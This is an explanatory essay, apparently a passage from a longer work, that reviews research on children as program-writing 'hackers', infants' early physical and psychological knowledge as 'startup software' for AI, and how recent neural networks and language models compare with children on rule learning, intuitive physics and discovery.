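*The child as hacker* (Rule, 2020), a doctoral thesis that Tenenbaum supervised, was a first attempt to formalise and test the view. The thesis used puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one list of numbers into another. Rules with longer descriptions were harder to learn, but predictions of difficulty were much better when they also took into account the kind of reasoning a rule involved, such as counting or treating different cases separately.

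A later, larger study, *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans* (Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues, 2024), compared 389 adults with six computer models on 100 of these rules. In each round, a participant saw a list, typed a guess at what the rule would turn it into, and then saw the correct answer. After 11 lists the rule changed. One easy rule turns [1, 3, 9, 7] into [1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7], and nearly everyone learned it within three examples. A much harder one turns [7, 9, 0, 2, 6, 8, 3, 4, 6] into [0, 9, 7, 4, 6, 3]. Its output is the third, second and first numbers, then always a 4, then the fifth and seventh. About half the participants never worked it out.

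The researchers' own model, MPL (short for MetaProgram Learner), does not only search for a program that fits the examples. It also searches for a series of revisions that will produce one. It has eight operations for revising programs, and it could solve the easy rule in three steps:

1. It memorises the examples, so its first "program" is just a list of inputs and outputs.
2. It breaks each example into smaller ones. The output for [1, 3, 9, 7] becomes 1, 1 followed by the output for [3, 9, 7], which in turn becomes 3, 3 followed by the output for [9, 7].
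3. It lines up these pieces, keeps what they have in common and replaces what differs with a variable. The result is a general rule: write the first number twice, then do the same to the rest of the list.

The harder rule needs only the first and third of these operations. Its program is long, but the recipe for producing it is short. MPL's prior takes both into account:

prior ∝ √(probability of the recipe × probability of the program)

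Suppose the chance of generating a program directly is one in 100 million, but the chance of generating a recipe for it is one in 100 (both numbers are invented). The formula gives √(10⁻⁸ × 10⁻²) = 10⁻⁵, or one in 100,000. A complicated program is therefore easier to reach if there is a simple way to derive it from the examples. It still carries some penalty for its length, which makes the model less likely to memorise everything.

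The most informative comparison was with Fleet, a model that makes random changes directly to programs, much as the 2012 algorithm does to theories. With up to 500,000 steps per list, both MPL and Fleet performed about as well as people. With only 5,000 steps, Fleet learned far fewer rules, while MPL's learning rate stayed at 84% or more of its level with 500,000. On a fixed set of examples, MPL's best programs after 5,000 steps scored higher on average than Fleet's after five million.

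Efficiency matters because people do not have time for millions of steps. Half of the participants' responses took less than 14.7 seconds. Rule and colleagues estimate that a slow responder could take 3,000 to 6,000 steps if each lasted 5 to 10 milliseconds, but only 30 to 60 if each lasted half a second or more. With 20 steps per list, MPL did worse but was still within the range of human performance.

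The other four models did not match the typical person even with a lot of computing. The best of them was Codex, an early code-writing language model from OpenAI, which learned about as many rules as a person at the 25th percentile. Later language models are far more capable, so that result is now weak evidence about neural networks in general. The comparison with Fleet remains more informative because both models could express the same programs and differed mainly in how they searched.

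MPL was much worse at rules that require repeating an operation through a list. It never predicted correctly for 12 of the 100 rules, and all 12 were of this kind. They included reversing a list and finding its largest number, which people got right well over half the time. MPL had an operation for only one limited form of repetition. The researchers had also chosen most of the 100 rules to suit the techniques they gave MPL, so it might do less well on a broader set.

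This is good evidence that several techniques make the search more efficient, but it tests only one part of the hacker view. MPL scores programs by their fit and by two kinds of simplicity. It does not consider modularity or fun, and it does not set its own goals. It also chooses its revisions at random, although the revisions use the examples. Schulz had already distinguished guidance from the data from guidance from the question in 2015. The participants were all adults, so the study does not show that children learn this way. Programming experience, however, seems to have made little difference, as participants who reported none averaged 49% correct, compared with 53% for those with substantial experience.

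### Children's patterns in Bolivia and California

The more recent *Children use algorithm induction to discover patterns in data* (Pitt, Leib and colleagues, 2026) tested about 140 children aged 3 to 13. Some attended preschools in Berkeley, California, but most were Tsimane' children from the Bolivian Amazon. Tsimane' communities live mainly by hunting, gathering, fishing and farming, and their schooling is irregular. If children in both places can find the rule behind an unfamiliar pattern, the ability probably does not depend on lessons or on one particular culture.

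In the first experiment, 97 children watched someone put coloured balls into two bins in a pattern, then continued it themselves. The simplest pattern was a red ball on the left, then a blue one on the right. In a harder one, the child had to place one ball of the first colour and two of the second. Children got 82% of the details right on average, with no reliable difference between those who had mastered counting and those who had not.

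Pitt and colleagues then hid one item at a time from each child's sequence and tried to predict it from the others. A model that looked for a short program behind the sequence was right 90% of the time for children who had not mastered counting. It predicted better than the alternative models for 95 of the 97 children. Those models used only how often each item appeared or which one or two items came before it. The comparison is weak because, as Pitt and colleagues acknowledge, such short sequences give the alternative models little to learn from.

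A child can continue a repeating pattern by copying, so the second experiment ruled out copying. Each of 43 Tsimane' children saw a row of shapes on a card, in a pattern such as ABBA or ABBCCC, and had to make its "sibling" from different shapes. Sometimes the new row had to be longer or include an extra kind of shape. In 45% of cases the child's row exactly matched a pattern the researchers had defined in advance as correct. The children's patterns were closer to the correct ones than chance would predict in 17 of the 18 combinations of pattern and task. The exception was ABBA with new shapes and the same length, where children often made ABAB, perhaps because they had just worked on an alternating pattern.

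The second experiment is the stronger evidence that children infer abstract rules, because ABBCCC never repeats and the new shapes prevented copying. It supports the idea of learning as program induction, on which the hacker view rests. It shows which rules children reached but not how they revised their ideas along the way, so it does not test hacking itself. The model used to analyse their answers evaluated programs only by brevity and fit, and it found them by random search. Pitt and colleagues leave the question of how people search so many possible programs to future work.

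### Whether the view explains too much

The hacker view includes so many values and techniques that it could seem to fit almost anything a child does. Valuing speed would explain why she switches to a faster method of adding, valuing ease would explain why she sticks with a slow one, and she might adopt a false idea because it is clever or fun. The 16 values and ten techniques can be paired in 160 ways, even before allowing for changing goals. The lists are also open-ended. The ten techniques don't include storing answers, the last step in the addition example, although the paper mentions it elsewhere.

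In 2020 Rule and colleagues described the hacker's values and techniques as "largely untested hypotheses". They noted that researchers had needed decades to turn the idea of the child as scientist into formal models. This is a fair defence of a new research programme, but in making it Rule and colleagues concede that the hacker view was not yet a theory that evidence could count against.

The 2024 study comes closest to an answer. Its model, MPL, has eight fixed operations, so it can be tested and fail, and it did fail on rules that most people could learn. But that failure is evidence only against those eight operations, because the researchers can always add more. They expect people to have many more techniques than MPL, and say they would be surprised to find that people do not flexibly combine techniques in ways that make learning much faster. Experiments could therefore contradict part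 of the claim about techniques.

The claim about values similarly requires researchers to say in advance which value matters to a child and what she will do because of it. For speed this is fairly easy. Starting from the larger number saves seven counts on 2 + 9 but only one on 4 + 5, so a child who cares about speed should discover that method sooner if she practises sums like 2 + 9. It is much harder to predict what a child who cares about elegance will do.

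## The infant's startup software as a route to AI

A child who improves her mental code must start with some. Tenenbaum thinks infants start with a good deal of it, and that engineers could build human-like AI from this code if they worked out what it is. In *Developing Intelligence Mission* (2022), a talk he shared with his MIT colleagues Rebecca Saxe and Laura Schulz, he asked the audience to imagine a machine "that starts like a baby and learns like a child". He said this could be the best bet for building general AI, though perhaps not the only one. A human child is the only known learning system that grows into full human intelligence reliably and, he added, safely.

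The British mathematician Alan Turing had proposed something similar in 1950. He suggested building a machine with a child's mind and then educating it, which he expected to be easier than building an adult mind. He supposed that a child's mind was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". Tenenbaum likes the proposal but says babies start out knowing more than Turing imagined and have cleverer ways of learning than copying things down.

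### Where the term comes from

The phrase "start-up software" comes from *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, a paper by Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), including Tenenbaum, that appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 2017. They define it as "cognitive capabilities present early in development". They draw on research by the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and others into *core knowledge*, an early and possibly innate understanding of objects, agents, number and space. Of these, they concentrate on objects (intuitive physics) and agents (intuitive psychology).

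Lake and colleagues defined the startup software by when its abilities appear. They said they were "agnostic" about whether the software is innate, because an early ability can help with later learning either way. Tenenbaum has leaned further towards innateness. His slides for *Reverse engineering common sense* include the label "computational nativism" and the advice "Build in fundamental structural principles, and learn the rest."

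Some of the software must start working after birth. According to the same slides, infants expect hidden objects to go on existing, and solid objects to block one another, within the first four months. They understand support at six or seven months, gravity and inertia at eight to ten, and centre of mass at ten to twelve. Tenenbaum would like to explain this sequence as a series of programs, each improving on the last. In 2022 he said that his group had made most of its progress on the starting state rather than on learning.

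### A game engine in the head

Video game designers rarely write their own physics. They use a game engine, which is ready-made software for simulating how objects move, how light falls on them and what the characters do. Tenenbaum and his collaborators propose that people understand the physical world with something similar:

1. From what she sees, a person estimates which objects are present, where they are and how heavy they are.
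2. A mental simulation moves the objects forward in small steps, using a rough version of Newton's laws.
3. Because her estimates are uncertain, she runs the simulation a few times with slightly different values. If a tower of blocks falls in seven runs out of ten, she judges that it has a 70% chance of falling.

The same program can also predict which way the tower will fall, or what would happen if the grey blocks were ten times heavier than the green ones. Its predictions fit adults' judgements well. PhysNet, a neural network that Facebook researchers built in 2016, needed 100,000 to 200,000 training scenes to learn whether towers of two to four cubes would fall. It then did as well as people on images of real towers, but it could predict only whether they would fall.

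Ernő Téglás, Luca Bonatti, Tenenbaum and others tested the idea on 12-month-olds in 2011. The infants watched objects of two colours bounce around inside a container like a gumball machine. A screen hid the objects for up to two seconds, and then one came out. The researchers varied the number of objects of each colour and how close each colour was to the exit.

Suppose three objects are yellow and one is blue, and the blue one is nearest the exit. If the screen hides them for only an instant, the simulation predicts that the blue one will come out, because the others haven't had time to reach the exit. If they stay hidden long enough to mix thoroughly, each object is equally likely to come out, so the blue one's chance drops to one in four. Infants looked longer at the outcomes that the simulation rated less probable, which psychologists take as a sign of surprise.

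This is good evidence that one-year-olds combine number, distance and time when they form expectations. It is weaker evidence that they do this by running a simulation, because any other process that weighed the three factors sensibly would produce the same looking times.

A later program, ADEPT, applied the idea to objects that pass behind screens. It uses a neural network to identify the objects, tracks several possible locations for each one while it is out of sight, and produces a measure of surprise when the picture contradicts them. Tenenbaum said in the 2022 talk that this measure resembled people's surprise, and that generic neural networks did worse. But he called much of ADEPT "hacky", and said that no model could yet pass more than one of the available sets of infant tests without retraining, whereas babies manage them all.

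### Planners with goals and costs

The proposed intuitive psychology treats other people as planners, who choose the action *a* that gives the greatest value of

U(a, s) = R(s) − C(a)

Here R(s) is the reward for reaching a goal state *s*, and C(a) is the cost of the action, based on the physical work it takes. If someone takes a high-cost action to reach a goal, an observer can infer that the reward is even higher.

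In 2017 Shari Liu, Ullman, Tenenbaum and Spelke tested whether 10-month-olds infer how much someone values a goal from the effort they will make to reach it. In their animations, a red character jumped a low barrier to reach a blue character but refused to jump a medium barrier. It did jump the medium barrier to reach a yellow character. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the low jump takes 2 units of effort and the medium jump takes 5. Reaching blue must then be worth between 2 and 5 units to the red character, and reaching yellow more than 5, so it likes yellow better. Infants seemed to reach the same conclusion, whether the obstacle was a barrier, a ramp or a gap.

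Infants might instead rely on simple cues, such as "a character who blocks another is bad", but Lake and colleagues argue that such cues soon fail. For example, A may be heading for a box when B blocks the way. If the box holds something harmful and A does not know it, B is being kind. If A knows and wants it anyway, B is being paternalistic. Each variation needs a new exception to the cue, whereas an observer who thinks of A and B as planners only has to change their assumptions about what A believes or wants.

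That is a strong argument about adults and older children, who handle such twists easily. It matters less for the barrier experiment, where infants would need only a single cue, that characters try harder for what they like. Lake and colleagues accept that psychologists disagree about whether infants think about mental states at all.

### The mind of a toddler

Tenenbaum's practical goal is a robot with the abilities of a child aged one and a half. He shows audiences a film of a toddler who decides to put a stack of two cups on top of a stack of three, and corrects his own mistakes along the way. In 2022 Tenenbaum said no robot could do what this boy did. In another film, from a study by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello, a man carrying books bumps into a cabinet several times. A toddler who has never seen anyone do this works out what the man wants and comes over to help.

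In an interview for AI2050's *Community Perspective*, Tenenbaum distinguished "AI that 'thinks like humans'" from "synthetic humans", which he does not want to build. He compared his work to aerodynamics, which explains how birds fly and also lets engineers build planes, rockets and balloons. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig used the same comparison to make nearly the opposite point in their AI textbook, which Lake and colleagues quote. They wrote that artificial flight succeeded when people stopped imitating birds. Both sides agree that engineers should copy the principles and leave out incidental biological details, but they disagree about whether an infant's early knowledge is one of those principles.

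The practical argument for building startup software into AI is faster learning. Lake and colleagues illustrated this with the Atari game Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo while jumping between ice floes. After a few minutes people played better than the neural networks of the time did after almost a thousand hours. One reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because people, unlike the network, bring years of experience to the game. Lake and colleagues replied that this was their point, since people never start from scratch.

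Pedro Tsividis, working with Tenenbaum, later built a program called EMPA that learns a small model of each game and sets itself goals to find out how things work. Over its first 20,000 frames of a game, about five minutes of play, it usually scored in the same range as a human player. Standard learning algorithms usually did no better than pressing buttons at random.

### DeepMind's reply

Nineteen researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, answered the 2017 paper with *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves* (Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues, 2017). They agreed that human-like intelligence needs rich models of the world and prior knowledge, but they wanted machines to learn those models with as little help from engineers as possible.

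They pointed out that physics and psychology are unusually easy to write down in advance, because whole sciences are devoted to them. Nobody has a comparable theory of conversation, Japanese cooking or ice skating. They were happy to build in very general assumptions, for example that an object is the same object wherever it appears in a picture, and let the system learn the details.

Botvinick and colleagues also questioned whether building in knowledge really reduces the experience a system depends on. Lake, Tenenbaum and Ruslan Salakhutdinov had written a program that could learn a new handwritten character from one example, because it already represented characters as pen strokes. A DeepMind network could produce new versions of a character after seeing it once, but only after extensive training on other characters, which Lake and colleagues had counted against it. Botvinick and colleagues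 replied that the program's designers had needed plenty of experience of their own before they thought of pen strokes, so the program depended on "the human designer's own 'pretraining'".

This reply is a good argument against using startup software as an engineering shortcut. It is weaker against the claim about infants, because their early knowledge, if it is innate, came from evolution rather than a designer. The point about cooking and conversation has held up well. Language models now converse fluently and can explain a recipe, and they learned this from text without anyone writing out a theory of cooking or conversation.

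Tenenbaum's more recent work takes some account of this. He told AI2050 that his group uses language models trained on a lot of computer code to translate what people say into programs that simulate the world. A machine could then build up knowledge by talking to people, without anyone having to write it all by hand. He regards the language model as an interface, not as the part that thinks.

This would extend startup software to subjects that no engineer could cover, but it fits awkwardly with the original plan. Tenenbaum stresses that children think before they can talk, and that language builds on what is already there. A machine that relies on a language model from the outset does not start like a baby, because it has already absorbed what he calls "hundreds of lifetimes" of human data.

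### What networks learn by watching

A network that learned an infant's physics just by watching videos would strongly support the rival view. The best-known attempt is V-JEPA, a type of network that learns by predicting a compressed description of the missing parts of a video, rather than their exact pixels. Researchers show it matched pairs of possible and impossible events and check which gives the larger prediction error, much as psychologists compare infants' looking times. According to Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Quentin Garrido and colleagues found in 2025 that V-JEPA could tell some possible events from impossible ones without any special training.

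A harder test, IntPhys 2, has more realistic lighting and moving cameras. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, used it to see whether networks learn more from the kind of video a child would see. They trained V-JEPA on video that three young children recorded with head-mounted cameras, and compared it with three other networks. A network that guessed would be right 50% of the time.

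| Who took the test | Training videos | Correct on IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 472 hours from children's head cameras | 50% |
| VideoMAE, a different design | A few hundred hours from the same cameras | 53% |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of online tutorials | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | More than 1.73 million hours, mostly from the internet | 52% |
| People | None | 96% |

Giving the networks thousands of times more video made almost no difference, and neither did using video filmed from a child's height. This counts against the idea that networks of this design can learn physics just by watching, but it does not prove that physics has to be built in. Each child wore the camera for only about two hours a week, and the recordings left out what the children felt and did. Su and colleagues suspect that networks may need data on actions as well as images.

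Even a correct answer may not reflect any knowledge of physics. Xu and Cai trained a V-JEPA network on another set of children's videos and checked whether its prediction error rose where and when the impossible event happened. For an early version of the network, the error over the whole picture gave the right answer on 66 of 150 pairs of videos, but in 19 of those 66 the extra error came from somewhere other than the impossible event. By the end of training, the whole-picture measure agreed much more often with the one limited to the relevant part of the picture. Larger networks kept fairly high accuracy on some principles when only the relevant part was counted, so networks do seem to learn some physics from video. But none of the four networks in the study reached 50% on whether moving objects keep their direction.

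### Reading the scene and simulating it

The most revealing recent test is *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which uses pairs of almost identical pictures with opposite outcomes. In one pair, for example, the first picture shows a box just far enough onto a table to stay there, and the second shows it slightly too far over the edge. Eleven video-generating networks had to show what would happen next. A network passed a pair only if it got both pictures right, so random guessing would pass 25% of the time.

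The best network passed 18.3%. The networks did worse than chance because they usually produced the same ending for both pictures. They did so even when the box was well past the edge, so fine measurement was not the only difficulty. When the researchers told the best network what should happen, it drew the right ending for both pictures 73.7% of the time.

Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model that takes both images and text, passed 87.3% of the pairs of real-world scenes by answering in words, compared with 31.3% for the best video network. When it could write short programs to measure the picture, it passed 93.3%. Luo and colleagues also let it rebuild each scene in a physics simulator, but running the simulation changed only 4 of 761 predictions.

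These results partly support both sides. Networks trained to predict video did not learn a usable representation of where objects are and what supports them, which is roughly what Lake and colleagues had feared. But a network trained on a much broader mixture of data did learn one, without being given an infant's physics. The simulator was nearly useless, but most of these scenes can be judged from a single measurement, such as how far a box hangs over an edge. A simulation should be more useful for predicting, say, which blocks will fall if someone bumps the table.

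Tests of intuitive psychology are fewer and older. When a person reaches for a toy several times, infants expect her to still want it after it has moved. Neural networks often treat the place she reached toward as the goal, according to a review in *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025). Tenenbaum reported in 2022 that his group's planning models did better than neural networks on a test of this kind. Most of these results come from networks much less capable than today's, so they are a poor guide to what a model like Gemini 4 Argon would do.

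### Whether thinking needs symbols

Lake, the first author of the startup software paper, took a more favourable view of neural networks in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025), which re-examined a classic argument for the language of thought. It starts from the fact that anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". A mind that combines symbols by rules would automatically have this ability, and critics once said that neural networks could not have it.

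Language models now routinely combine familiar elements in new ways. Even with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, about 67% of the sentences it produced had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training text. Neural networks can also learn rules from a few examples after training on many small learning problems. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that people's ability to combine ideas no longer shows that they think in symbols. This weakens the 2012 argument that children search a rugged landscape of symbolic theories.

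They still see a role for symbols. The networks acquired these abilities from language, mathematics and computer code, which are all symbolic systems, so symbols may still be the best description of the problem a mind has to solve. The networks also needed far more data than a child gets. People learn a language from roughly 10 million to 100 million words, while large language models train on trillions. Networks trained on only as much data as a child gets do not yet show strong symbolic abilities.

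### Machines that make discoveries

In 2012 Ullman and colleagues doubted that a "gradient-based learning machine" would explain how children learn or replace scientists. The doubt about scientists now looks wrong. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and an internal version of its Claude model had found the core of the algorithm with no human input.

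3-SAT is the famous logic problem of deciding whether some combination of *n* yes-or-no choices can satisfy a list of conditions, each of which can be met in up to three ways. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps, or about a million trillion trillion for 100 choices. Many results in computer science rested on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that any method for solving 3-SAT needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with *n*. The new algorithm refutes it, because its exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in the same month, with a machine-checked proof, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

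Claude, like other language models, learned by gradient descent, so machines that learn this way can discover things that experts had not found and, in this case, had widely assumed to be impossible. But Claude had first trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including mathematics, so its success does not explain how a four-year-old works out that there are two kinds of magnetic pole after playing with a few blocks. Ullman and colleagues had treated explaining children and replacing scientists as equally unlikely, but progress toward replacing scientists turned out to need very little progress in explaining children.

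Alison Gopnik still sees a large gap between children and machines. In her July essay *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, Gopnik (2026) explains it through three stories, about a golem, a pot of stone soup and a digital child. She also told the first two in an earlier talk, which Alene Dawson described for the John Templeton Foundation. The golem is a clay creature that comes to life and escapes control, which Gopnik considers the wrong picture of today's AI. She prefers the folk tale in which travellers promise to make soup from stones and the villagers supply all the real ingredients. She thinks language models similarly combine what millions of people have written.

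In the talk Gopnik said that four-year-olds are "incredibly good" at thinking of something new, and that large models are "terrible" at it. The 3-SAT result contradicts the statement about models as a general claim. GPT-4's success with the five boxes and 13 keys does too, though on a smaller scale and with the head start of a written description. Gopnik could answer that the new algorithm is still made from mathematics that people had already written down. That may be true, but human mathematicians also build on what others have written, so it doesn't show that the result isn't new.

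Gopnik's claim about exploration is harder to dismiss. When asked what would change her mind, she described a system that could explore the physical world by itself and revise its ideas based on what it found, as a two-year-old does. Claude could find its algorithm without touching anything. EMPA experiments, but only in simple video games. In 2022 Tenenbaum showed a program that chose its own goals as it explored a simulated space, and said his colleagues were trying the same model in a real robot. That is closer to what Gopnik described, but finding your way around a room is still very different from pulling two beads apart to see which one makes the machine work.
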